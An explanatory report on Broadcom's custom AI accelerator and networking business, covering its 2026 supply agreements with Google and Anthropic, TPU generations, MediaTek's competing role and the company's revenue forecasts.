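# Broadcom's custom AI chip business after the April 2026 Google and Anthropic agreements

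## What Broadcom sells and how a custom AI chip is made

Broadcom is a semiconductor and software company based in Palo Alto, California. Its products range from Wi-Fi chips and disk-drive controllers to VMware software for company data centres. Most of its recent growth has come from custom chips for artificial intelligence. A customer such as Google decides what a chip should do. Broadcom turns the design into something a factory can make, pays for the manufacturing and sells the customer the finished chip. It also sells the networking chips that connect thousands of these AI chips into one machine.

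On 6 April 2026 Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply Google's AI chips, and an expanded arrangement to supply Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That spring Broadcom was forecasting more than $100 billion in AI chip revenue for fiscal 2027, up from about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. On the results call of 2 September 2026, transcribed in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, chief executive Hock Tan raised the forecast to about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028. He attributed the demand to six customers, and said Broadcom was helping to arrange finance for two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI.

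### Accelerators, GPUs and XPUs

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce each word of an answer, a computer multiplies these weights by the numbers that represent the text so far, which takes billions of multiplications. An ordinary processor does a few of these at once, while an AI accelerator does many thousands. AI companies need accelerators both for training, when they adjust the weights, and for inference, when the finished model answers users.

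The best-known accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia sells on the open market. A GPU has thousands of small programmable cores. Engineers write short programs, called kernels, that direct the cores through each operation, so the same chip can train a language model or simulate weather. This flexibility takes extra chip area and electricity, because part of the chip fetches and decodes instructions and part supports workloads that a given buyer may never run.

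A custom accelerator, which Broadcom calls an XPU, gives up some flexibility. The oldest large example is Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Its core is a grid of units that multiply and add, each passing its result to its neighbour, so that a number fetched once from memory is used in many multiplications. Moving a number across a chip takes far more energy than multiplying it, so the grid does more work per watt. Tan argued on the 11 December 2025 earnings call that the designer of an XPU can build into hardware what the user of a GPU has to do in software (AllMind transcript, *Q4 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call*).

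A custom chip has a large design cost that falls on a single buyer, whereas Nvidia spreads its design costs over all its customers. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a design programme costs $500 million and that each finished chip saves $5,000 against a GPU that does the same work. The customer breaks even at 100,000 chips. A bank with a few thousand accelerators should therefore buy GPUs, while a company that fills whole data centres with one kind of work has a reason to design its own chip. As a result, there are few XPU customers, and each is very large.

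Custom chips are also risky because a chip takes years to design and then stays in service for years more. If AI companies moved to a kind of model that needed different arithmetic, GPU owners could write new kernels, but XPU owners might have to wait for the next generation of chips. In practice, TPUs have been less narrow than this suggests. Google designed them around its own models, but Tan noted in December that Apple and the AI companies Cohere and SSI rent them through Google's cloud.

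The size of the XPU's cost advantage is harder to establish. Tan claimed in September 2026 that an XPU does the work at less than half the cost of a GPU. He was answering Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, who had divided Broadcom's revenue forecast by the computing capacity behind it. Rasgon calculated $11 billion to $12 billion for each gigawatt of electrical power the hardware needs, and said that competitors had suggested something like $40 billion. Tan replied that these figures supported his point. They support it less than he suggested, because Rasgon's lower figure is only what Broadcom receives. The customer also pays its own chip designers, its compiler programmers and the suppliers of whatever Broadcom leaves out. Gigawatts also measure how much electricity the hardware draws, not how much work it does. A saving is plausible, since the customer avoids Nvidia's margin on the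 processor, but the claim of "less than half" comes from the company selling the chips.

### From architecture to finished part

**Architecture.** Google's engineers start a TPU by deciding how many multiplying units the chip will have, which number formats it will handle, how much memory will sit beside it and how it will exchange data with neighbouring chips. They describe the logic in a specialised programming language and write the software that translates AI models into instructions for the chip. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes such chips as products the company builds to each customer's specifications. The architecture belongs to the customer, who benefits if it suits their models well. Google earns nothing directly from this step, but it later gets cheaper computing for its own services and rent from cloud customers.

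**Physical design.** Broadcom turns the description of the chip's logic into a physical layout. It places billions of transistors on a piece of silicon, routes the wires between them, and makes sure that signals arrive on time and no region overheats, all within the rules of a particular factory process. It also contributes existing circuits that it can adapt for each customer's chip. The most important are its SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) circuits, which combine many parallel streams of data into a few very fast ones, send them over a handful of wires and separate them at the other end. An accelerator that works in a group of thousands spends much of its time exchanging data, so a slow SerDes would leave its multiplying units idle.

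Tan listed Broadcom's contributions to a TPU as SerDes, the links between chips within a package, memory integration, and packaging. He emphasized speed most, claiming that Broadcom has consistently taken TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else and without redoing a finished design. Broadcom bases its claim to a share of the money on this engineering, and spends a good part of its own money on it. The whole company spent $11.0 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, and 57% of its roughly 33,000 employees worked in R&D.

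A customer could try to do this step too. It would hire physical designers, license the SerDes and buy wafers directly from the factory, which the industry calls customer-owned tooling. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked in December 2025 whether Broadcom's largest customers were heading that way. Tan called the idea overblown. He argued that chip technology keeps changing and that a company competing on AI models has better uses for its engineers, especially while Nvidia keeps improving the GPUs that any custom chip must compete with. That argument is reasonable for a lab building its first chip, but less obviously right for Google, which has a decade of experience and already uses a second design partner, Taiwan's MediaTek, for some TPU versions. Broadcom warns shareholders in its annual report that customers may turn to competitors or develop products internally.

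**Silicon.** Broadcom sends the completed layout to a factory, or foundry, in a step called tape-out. The foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the design layer by layer onto silicon discs, called wafers, over several months. A mistake found afterwards can mean a corrected design, a second tape-out and another wait, which is why Tan stresses avoiding a second tape-out. TSMC owns the manufacturing process but has no claim on the design. Broadcom pays TSMC for wafers and can sell only as many chips as TSMC has the capacity to make.

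TSMC produced about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom bought from outside manufacturers in fiscal 2025. Broadcom believes that its needs take up a meaningful share of TSMC's capacity. Yet it generally buys from its contract manufacturers by purchase order, without long-term capacity commitments. TSMC also makes chips for Broadcom's competitors and could give another customer priority at short notice. It has raised its prices before.

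**Memory and packaging.** An accelerator's weights have to be stored near the processor, so the processor shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Specialist memory makers produce the stacks. A packaging plant mounts them beside the processor and attaches the assembly to a substrate, the layered board that connects the silicon to the rest of the machine. TSMC does some of this work, as do firms such as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Amkor. Tan said in December 2025 that Broadcom was building a plant in Singapore to take over part of the advanced packaging, mainly to secure supply. Custom accelerators now combine several pieces of silicon in one package, so packaging them has become as demanding as designing any single piece.

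**Sale.** Broadcom then sells the finished part to the customer at a price that covers the wafers, memory, packaging and its own margin. In the quarter that ended on 2 November 2025, its semiconductor division kept about 68 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of goods, and 59 cents after research and operating costs as well, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). These figures are averages across all its chips. Margins on AI products are lower, partly because Broadcom doesn't earn its usual margin on the HBM.

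Broadcom sometimes sells a whole rack, which is a cabinet of accelerators with their networking, power supply and cooling. Anthropic's first orders were for racks built around Google's TPUs. Tan called this a "system sale" and said that Broadcom takes responsibility for the entire system and certifies that it runs. Racks bring in more revenue per chip but lower the gross margin percentage. If a chip costs Broadcom $32 to make and sells for $100, the gross margin is 68%. If Broadcom adds $50 of other companies' parts and charges $50 for them, its profit is still $68, but revenue rises to $150 and the margin falls to 45%.

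If a customer changes its plans, Broadcom can be left with custom chips that no other company can use. It warns that it may be unable to resell custom parts or recover its costs, and that winning a design does not guarantee any sales. Nvidia has less of this problem because it can offer GPUs from a cancelled order to the next buyer in the queue.

### The network between the chips

The largest AI models do not fit on one accelerator, and training one takes tens of thousands of accelerators, connected by two kinds of link. Scale-up links join the accelerators within a cluster, typically inside a rack, so tightly that they can work almost as a single processor. The accelerators exchange partial results many times for every word the model handles, so even tiny delays add up. Scale-out links connect clusters across a data centre, over longer distances, and tolerate somewhat more delay.

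Broadcom's main products here are its Tomahawk switches, chips that take in data on hundreds of connections and send each packet out on the right one. They use Ethernet, the open standard that also runs office networks. Tomahawk 6 moves about 102 terabits a second, enough for roughly 500 connections at 200 gigabits a second or 1,000 at 100 gigabits. With more connections per switch, a large cluster needs fewer layers of switches, which reduces power use and delay.

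Tomahawk 6 was first used in scale-out networks. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, said in September 2026 that nearly all the large AI operators building XPUs with Broadcom had deployed it, as had others that were not building XPUs with the company. Broadcom has a separate low-latency switch for scale-up networks, Tomahawk Ultra, which customers were just beginning to install at that time. By then Broadcom had also sent the design of Tomahawk 7, which has twice the capacity of Tomahawk 6, to the factory. It also sells network cards, lasers and other optical parts, and signal-processing chips that clean up data after it travels through a long cable or fibre.

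Networking gives Broadcom a second way to earn from AI that depends less on any single chip design, because GPU clusters need switches too. However, Broadcom cannot assume that every XPU sale will bring a networking sale. Blayne Curtis, an analyst at Jefferies, pointed out in December 2025 that Google uses its own networking. In the quarter that ended in early August 2026, XPUs made up 73% of Broadcom's $16.7 billion in AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion, leaving about $4.5 billion for networking.

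### Fiscal years, AI revenue and gigawatts

Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 2 November 2026. Chips that Broadcom delivers in the last two months of calendar 2027 will count towards fiscal 2028, so a customer's plans for "2027" and Broadcom's forecast for fiscal 2027 may cover different months. In the table, the fiscal 2024 figure is calculated from the growth rate that Tan gave for fiscal 2025, and the fiscal 2026 figure includes a final quarter that Broadcom will not report until 9 December 2026.

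| Fiscal year | Last day | AI semiconductor revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 November 2024 | about $12 billion |
| 2025 | 2 November 2025 | $20 billion |
| 2026 | 1 November 2026 | $58 billion (guidance) |
| 2027 | 31 October 2027 | about $115 billion (forecast) |
| 2028 | 29 October 2028 | $230 billion (forecast) |

AI semiconductor revenue, shown in the last column, covers XPUs and the racks built on them, Ethernet switches, network cards and optical components. It excludes software and all chips for phones, broadband boxes, storage and industrial uses. It is not one of Broadcom's two reporting segments, which are semiconductor solutions and infrastructure software. Management decides which sales to include, and this takes some judgement because, as Broadcom notes, its networking products serve both AI and other work. A switch sold through a distributor, for example, is harder to classify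 than an XPU made for Google.

The number includes memory and other bought-in parts that Broadcom charges its customers for, so it overstates how much of the value Broadcom creates. It also counts chips before they are in use, because Broadcom books most of its product sales when ownership passes to the buyer in Penang, Malaysia. At that point the data centre may still lack a roof or a power connection. Tan acknowledged in September 2026 that when he set the forecast, he was very much considering whether customers could put the chips to work on time.

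Companies now tend to measure large orders for AI hardware in gigawatts rather than numbers of chips. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each accelerator, with its share of networking and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), one gigawatt supplies about 670,000 of them. Gigawatts suit both supplier and customer, because the customer is often short of electricity and buildings and signs for them years ahead, before anyone knows exactly which chips it will install. Chip counts would also mislead, since one new accelerator may replace several old ones. Gigawatts are an imprecise measure, though, because companies do not always make clear whether the figure covers the chips alone or the whole site. The dollar value of a gigawatt also changes with each chip generation and with how much of the rack the supplier provides.

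### The business before April 2026

Google's work on TPUs goes back about ten years. For most of that time, custom chips were a modest part of Broadcom's business, and the company was better known for networking and, after it bought VMware in November 2023, for software. Broadcom (2025) reported AI revenue of $5.2 billion for the quarter to 3 August 2025, up 63% from a year earlier. AI revenue rose to $6.5 billion in the next quarter, up 74% from a year earlier, and Tan told analysts that it had grown more than tenfold in the eleven quarters since the company began to report it.

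Broadcom (2025) announced revenue of $63.9 billion for fiscal 2025, including $36.9 billion from semiconductors. The written announcement includes the 74% growth rate and a forecast of $8.2 billion in AI revenue for the following quarter, but the annual AI total of $20 billion comes from Tan's remarks on the call that afternoon. Tan's figures for the final quarter, $6.5 billion of AI revenue and $4.6 billion of other chip revenue, add up to the $11.1 billion of chip revenue in the announcement.

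Broadcom's semiconductor revenue rose by $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025. AI revenue rose by nearly $8 billion, up 65% to $20 billion, so sales of all its other chips must have fallen by about $1 billion. AI made up more than half of semiconductor revenue and close to a third of the company's total revenue.

Tan also said that day that Broadcom had a backlog of more than $73 billion in AI orders, which he expected it to deliver over the next 18 months. The software backlog was also $73 billion, and the total backlog was $162 billion. AI switches made up more than $10 billion of the AI backlog, and Broadcom also had record orders for lasers and signal-processing chips. Tan said that switch orders were even stronger than accelerator orders because customers build the network first.

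He asked analysts to treat the $73 billion as a minimum. Broadcom takes six months to a year to fill an order, depending on the product, so customers still had time to add orders for the later part of the period. He has been right so far. Spread evenly over six quarters, the $73 billion would have put about $49 billion into fiscal 2026, and Broadcom's guidance for that year is now $58 billion. Orders in the backlog could still fall through, and the annual report lists cancelled, reduced and delayed orders among the risks of the AI business.

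Broadcom counted five XPU customers in December 2025. Google designs its own chip, and Tan said two unnamed customers were on a multi-year path to doing the same. Anthropic, the fourth, was buying Google's design. The fifth, also unnamed, had just placed a first order of $1 billion for delivery in late 2026. Tan regarded a switch from GPUs to TPUs as a transaction, which a company can reverse with its next order, and developing an accelerator as a commitment lasting years. By that reasoning, Anthropic, already among Broadcom's largest AI customers by orders, could leave more easily than the customers developing their own chips.

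Broadcom was used to this kind of concentration, since its five largest end customers already accounted for about 40% of its revenue. A newer concern was whether some customers could pay. In the annual report it filed that December, Broadcom told shareholders that some AI customers might lack the capital for the hardware they needed. Large customers had begun asking to lease racks or pay later, and Broadcom cautioned that agreeing could leave it exposed if a customer defaulted.

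## The April 2026 filing and the Google agreement through 2031

Broadcom disclosed its two new supply contracts with Google in a single sentence of a short notice to the US securities regulator. Many news reports gave the chip contract an end date that Broadcom had not clearly stated.

### Two contracts in one sentence

Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), dated 6 April, covers two contracts with Google. Under a Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply custom TPUs for Google's future TPU generations. Under a Supply Assurance Agreement, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next-generation AI racks "through up to 2031". The filing also covers Anthropic's order for Google-designed chips.

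The date comes at the end of the sentence, in the phrase about rack components. Broadcom describes each contract separately, so the natural reading is that 2031 applies to the components and that the TPU contract has no stated end. The date could also cover both contracts, but the grammar does not require that reading. "Up to" makes 2031 a limit, so the supply of some parts could stop earlier. For TPUs, Broadcom mentions only "future generations", without saying how many.

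Many readers treated the contracts as one. Varghese (2026), in *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips*, reported for Reuters that Broadcom would supply both chips and components through 2031. Verdict (2026) described the contracts separately and gave the 2031 date only for the components. By the end of April, a JPMorgan analyst was calling the arrangement a five-year deal. On the September call transcribed by StatementDog, Tan also spoke of a single agreement covering TPUs and AI networking, but the latest year he mentioned for TPU demand was 2029.

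Broadcom disclosed no price for either contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted lower margins in return for a longer commitment. It also gave no volume or minimum purchase for Google, although the same filing gives a quantity (3.5 gigawatts) and a starting year for Anthropic. Broadcom did not claim to be Google's only supplier or explain who pays if a chip arrives late or Google cancels an order. Google may have accepted firm obligations on all these points, but shareholders cannot count on them.

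The rules for Form 8-K partly explain why Broadcom left these details out. US public companies use the form to announce important events between quarterly results, and report each type of event under a numbered item. A company that signs a material contract outside its ordinary business must report it under Item 1.01 and describe the main terms. Item 8.01, "Other Events", is a voluntary heading for news that no other item requires but that the company considers important to shareholders. Broadcom used Item 8.01, which let it decide how much to reveal, and attached neither contract. It presumably regards selling chips to Google as ordinary business, which is reasonable after ten years of doing so. The heading does not make the contracts tentative, since Broadcom wrote that the companies "have entered into" them.

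MediaTek competes with Broadcom for Google's work, so it had reason to play the contracts down. When JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked whether MediaTek might sign something similar, chief financial officer David Ku replied that "nobody knows the detail" of such agreements. He added that anyone can sign an agreement and that what matters is whether a company delivers the revenue (MediaTek, 2026). The public terms do give too little detail to support a revenue estimate.

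### Why the shares rose

Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in after-hours trading on 6 April. The next morning they were trading at $323.73, up about 3%, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research (2026), which implies a previous close of about $314. TIKR's *Broadcom Stock Climbs 6% After Securing Google AI Chip Supply Deal* put the rise on 7 April at 6%, or roughly $333 a share. Broadcom has about 4.9 billion shares, so a 3% rise added about $46 billion to its market value, more than its chip division's revenue in fiscal 2025.

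That is a large response to a renewal with an existing customer. Investors already knew that Google wanted more chips. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* (2026) recounts that Tan told analysts in March he expected even stronger demand from the next TPU generations in 2027 and beyond. But he could not promise at the time that Google would buy those generations from Broadcom. Google had brought in MediaTek, and analysts had been asking since at least December whether large customers would do more of the design work in-house.

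A company's share price reflects the chance that it will lose a customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google's business makes up 30% of Broadcom's value and that investors see a 20% chance of losing it. If a new contract cuts that chance to 10%, the shares should rise by about 3%, even if Google orders no extra chips.

Although the shares had more than doubled in twelve months, they also had recent losses to recover. Schaeffer's put their loss for 2026 at 5.8% and noted that options traders had been bearish. Ranasinghe (2026), in *Broadcom Stock Surges On Deals With Google And Anthropic*, described investors as increasingly jittery.

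It is impossible to say how much of the rise was due to Google, because Broadcom announced the larger Anthropic order in the same filing, and that order was newer and easier to value. The filing is better evidence that Google does not plan to drop Broadcom soon than it is of long-term demand. TIKR, which sells stock-research tools, argued that the two deals confirm such demand, but that goes too far for Google because Broadcom disclosed no quantity.

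### Ironwood, TPU 8t and TPU 8i

Broadcom was supplying Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, when it signed the contracts. Tan said in September that Broadcom had shipped Ironwood in high volume to both Google and Anthropic during the summer quarter. He called the chip optimized for inference, while Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units* describes it more broadly as a chip for training, reasoning and inference. Google links up to 9,216 of the chips in a pod, which works as one machine with a peak speed of 42.5 exaflops, or 42.5 billion billion calculations a second.

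On 22 April, sixteen days after the filing, Google announced that the eighth generation of its TPUs would include separate chips for training and inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains why Google's engineers split the design.

Training takes a lot of arithmetic spread across many chips, and each chip exchanges data mostly with its neighbours. Google therefore connects TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. Up to 9,600 chips form one pod, and another network can connect more than 134,000 chips.

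A model generates its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. The multiplying units often sit idle while this data arrives, so TPU 8i has less computing power than 8t but more memory and faster access to it. Its on-chip memory is three times the size of Ironwood's. Google's launch post, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, says the company chose this size to suit the KV caches of reasoning models in everyday service.

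Google also changed how 8i chips are connected. Many recent models are made up of specialist sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Those experts may be on any chip, so data often has to travel far. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest trip covers half of each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Google's new layout, Boardfly, links boards directly into groups and the groups to one another, which cuts the longest trip to seven hops.

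| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training large models | Inference and reasoning |
| Peak speed with four-bit numbers | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Largest pod | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |
| Broadcom's or MediaTek's | MediaTek's | Broadcom's |

Google claims that TPU 8t gives up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood, and that 8i gives up to 80% more inference per dollar. It also advertises nearly three times as much computing power per pod for 8t, but part of that gain comes from using four-bit numbers, which Ironwood could not work with directly. Gupta and Mugazambi write that this doubles the speed of the multiplying units. Without that doubling, an 8t pod would be about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood pod.

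The last row of the table comes from Tan, because Google's engineers name neither supplier. At first the press was unsure which supplier had designed which chip. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) linked MediaTek to 8t and gave that chip the code name Zebrafish, while StorageReview used the same code name for 8i. On MediaTek's April call, Sunny Lin of UBS said it was a bit surprising that MediaTek's chip appeared to be the training chip. Chief executive Rick Tsai would not confirm this, replying that both chips could do the job and that the growth of the whole market mattered more than "a T or I".

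Google has since added two more systems to the eighth generation. TPU 8i Max has twice the computing power and memory bandwidth of 8i, and TPU 8tx is for customers with especially sensitive data. Google does not name a design partner for these either, so 8t and 8i alone may not show how it is dividing the design work for the generation.

### What Google gains from MediaTek

MediaTek earned about half of its revenue from phone chips in early 2026. It refers to its TPU customer only as a large US data-centre operator. Tom's Hardware dates MediaTek's entry into TPU work to December 2025 and notes that this ended the exclusive role Broadcom had held since 2015. The work must have begun earlier, because in October 2025 Tsai was already forecasting $1 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025).

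Price is one reason for Google to want a second partner. Counterpoint estimates that Broadcom's turnkey arrangement, in which Google buys the finished part, includes a 15% to 20% markup, which Google hopes to avoid by dividing the work differently with MediaTek. If the markup is on cost, it comes to $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion of every $10 billion Google spends. Google won't save all of that, since MediaTek needs a profit too and Google would have to manage more of the work. Still, MediaTek appears to charge less. EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026) reports a company-wide gross margin forecast of about 45%, against roughly 67% for Broadcom's chip division in the summer. Both averages include many other products, so the comparison is rough.

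Google may also learn to do more of the work itself. Tsai said in April that helping customers improve their own capability is central to MediaTek's business model. Broadcom has more to lose from Google gaining that capability than from a rival's lower price, because a customer that can do its own physical design doesn't need Broadcom or MediaTek for it.

A second partner gives Google only limited protection against shortages. TSMC makes both eighth-generation chips with the same family of manufacturing processes, so a problem at TSMC would affect both. The chips also use the same type of high-bandwidth memory. But MediaTek can bring its own wafer allocation. It expected worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by about 15% in 2026, and an analyst on the April call suggested that it could move the spare capacity to AI chips.

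Packaging may offer more protection in the next generation. Tsai said in April that MediaTek was investing in two packaging methods, but did not name them. *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that by the October call, managers were answering rumours about yields from EMIB, a packaging method that Intel developed. If Google adopts EMIB, it will depend less on TSMC's packaging lines but will rely on a less established process.

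TPU 8t and 8i are also imperfect substitutes for each other. Google can run training or inference on either, so a delay to 8t would not necessarily stop its work. But Google would lose some of the efficiency it gained by splitting the design.

MediaTek's share of the TPU business has grown quickly. In April it raised its forecast for 2026 from $1 billion to $2 billion. In October it said that its first accelerator would bring in $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter and about $16 billion in 2027, or roughly a fifth of the custom accelerator market, which it had valued at $80 billion. That market estimate is probably too low. If accelerators continue to make up about three-quarters of Broadcom's AI revenue, Broadcom's own forecast for fiscal 2027 includes about $84 billion from accelerators. Counterpoint expects MediaTek to supply 26% of custom AI server chips by 2028, close to five million units,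 second to Broadcom.

The next chip MediaTek is designing for the same customer will take longer. In April, MediaTek planned to start mass production by the end of 2027. In October, it said high-volume production was on track for the first quarter of 2028 and denied that the project was late. Both statements can be true if production starts slowly in December 2027, but the October schedule gives MediaTek more time.

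Google appears to be widening the competition further. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reported in August that Google's growing list of partners had raised doubts about future orders for both Broadcom and MediaTek. According to TrendForce, Jeff Pu of GF Securities regards MediaTek's Icefish design as the only officially confirmed project for the tenth-generation TPU. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also bought part of MediaTek's $3.9 billion convertible bond issue in August, although Nvidia took $3.5 billion of it (Reuters, *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue 'for sure'*, 2026).

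None of this conflicts with the April filing, because Broadcom can develop TPUs for every future generation without developing every TPU in each one. The Supply Assurance Agreement may protect Broadcom even when MediaTek wins a design, because Broadcom described the components as parts for Google's AI racks, not only for racks that hold Broadcom's TPUs. Google uses its own networking, but the agreement shows that it still plans to buy some of the parts from Broadcom.

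### Tan's claims in September

On the September call, Tan used TPU 8i to argue that Broadcom's lead over MediaTek is hard to close. He said Broadcom was already shipping 8i, ahead of MediaTek's 8t, even though work on 8t had started earlier.

MediaTek's own dates support Tan on which chip shipped first. Broadcom began production shipments of 8i in the quarter that ended in early August, and MediaTek told investors that its first accelerator began shipping in September. But MediaTek was not late by its own schedule. In April it expected revenue from the chip in the fourth quarter, and in July, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported, it was still planning volume production for that quarter. Only Tan has said publicly that 8t started first. Even if he is right, a company's first TPU should take longer than the latest one from a rival that has built them for ten years. Whether MediaTek's next chip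 arrives on time will be a better test.

Tan also claimed that 8i matches or surpasses Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of GPU. He did not cite a test or say whether he was comparing chips, racks, or work done per dollar. Tom's Hardware compared the published specifications and concluded that the eighth-generation TPUs do not close the gap with Nvidia or AMD, the other large GPU maker. Google is more cautious than Tan and has published gains for 8i only over Ironwood, its own earlier chip.

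Tan could still be right about some kinds of work. Peak speed matters less in inference when the chip often waits for data, and 8i's large on-chip memory and shorter network paths should reduce that waiting. A fair comparison would run the same model on both systems, with the same limit on response time, and measure the cost of each answer. Cloud customers cannot run that test yet because Google Cloud still lists 8i as "coming soon".

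Tan's most important claim for shareholders was that Broadcom plans to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year for the next several years under the long-term agreement. He expects successive generations now in development to meet growing demand in 2028 and 2029. This is much more than Broadcom disclosed in April, but it is a plan, and Google has not publicly accepted it as a minimum.

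The figure is at least consistent with his other remarks. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein added up the deployments Tan had described and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027, including about six for Anthropic and OpenAI. At Rasgon's estimate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, the remaining four would bring Broadcom $44 billion to $48 billion. That total covers Google, Meta and two smaller customers, and includes networking as well as TPUs. Google could therefore account for tens of billions of dollars, though perhaps not much more than $30 billion or $40 billion.

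Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google was not taking more chips when it keeps telling investors it is short of computing capacity. Tan talked at length about how Anthropic and OpenAI would pay for their chips but did not explain Google's orders. Google may be giving part of its growth to MediaTek, or it may lack sites that are ready for more hardware. Tan expects Anthropic, which uses chips that Google designed, to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027.

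## Anthropic's order for Google-designed chips

Anthropic has no accelerator of its own. It relies heavily on the TPU, on which Google also runs Gemini, a rival to Anthropic's Claude.

### A Google chip through Broadcom

Most outside users rent TPUs through Google Cloud. Anthropic does too, but Broadcom also supplies TPU hardware for Anthropic's use without selling it to Google first. The engineering work is the same in both cases.

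Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic explained in April what Google earns when Broadcom supplies a TPU to someone else. Google presumably charges for the design in some form. It also has other reasons to allow such sales. Higher volumes spread its design costs over more chips, and it owns part of Anthropic.

Someone must also house and power the chips. In its April filing, Broadcom mentioned talks with "certain operational and financial partners" but did not name them. One candidate is Fluidstack, which builds and runs data centres for AI developers and is Anthropic's partner in a $50 billion programme of US data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) called the April agreement a major expansion of that programme but did not say that Fluidstack would house the new TPUs.

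Anthropic calls its wider plan Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computers inside, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic aims to rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing capacity but also compete with it and could keep scarce capacity for themselves.

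Getting TPUs through Broadcom makes Anthropic somewhat less dependent on Google. Google cannot easily reassign leased machines to its own models, but Anthropic still needs Google for the software and the next generation of the chip. Anthropic also becomes more dependent on Broadcom, which has agreed to be both its supplier and its lender. According to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story from 1 October, Anthropic warned investors that these two roles create potential conflicts of interest, and that Broadcom's pricing could limit how much capacity Anthropic can obtain.

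### The gigawatt figures

Anthropic and Google announced the first large expansion in October 2025. Anthropic would get access to as many as a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, and well over a gigawatt of capacity would come online in 2026.

In September 2025 Tan told analysts that an unnamed new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks. Many people guessed that it was OpenAI. On Broadcom's December call, Tan said the buyer was Anthropic, the order was for racks of Ironwood chips, and Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion of equipment for delivery in late 2026. These orders probably overlap with the October announcement, because both concern TPUs for 2026 and Tan later put Anthropic's needs for that year at 1 gigawatt.

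| Date | Amount for Anthropic | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Well over 1 GW in 2026 | Agreement with Google |
| December 2025 | $21 billion of equipment, mostly or wholly for 2026 | Two orders placed with Broadcom |
| March 2026 | 1 GW in 2026, more than 3 GW in 2027 | Demand as Tan described it |
| April 2026 | About 3.5 GW, beginning in 2027 | Signed agreement, with a condition on use |
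| September 2026 | 5 GW in 2027 and a further 10 GW in 2028 | Tan's forecast |

The 3.5 gigawatts in one of the last two rows are probably part of the 5 in the other, so Anthropic probably didn't add 1.5 gigawatts to its order over the summer. Broadcom wrote in April that the 3.5 gigawatts were "part of the multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity Anthropic had committed to, so the total was larger from the start. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which predates the public prospectus, put the whole agreement with Google and Broadcom at five gigawatts. On this reading, Anthropic gets the other 1.5 gigawatts from Google.

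The size of Anthropic's lease supports the same conclusion. KSL reports that Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and that Broadcom's loan could finance about a third of it. The research group Epoch AI reports that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to an earlier lease of slightly more than 1 gigawatt. At that price, $125.2 billion would pay for about 3.6 gigawatts, which is close to the amount in the April filing and well short of five. The match could be a coincidence, since the price of a gigawatt changes with each chip generation.

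If 1.5 gigawatts do come from Google, Tan's 5 gigawatts may include chips that Google will pay for. His figure would then reflect how much Anthropic will use but overstate how much Broadcom depends on Anthropic's ability to pay. The delivery schedule may also have changed between April and September, since Broadcom said in April only that the 3.5 gigawatts would begin in 2027, whereas Tan placed all 5 gigawatts in that year.

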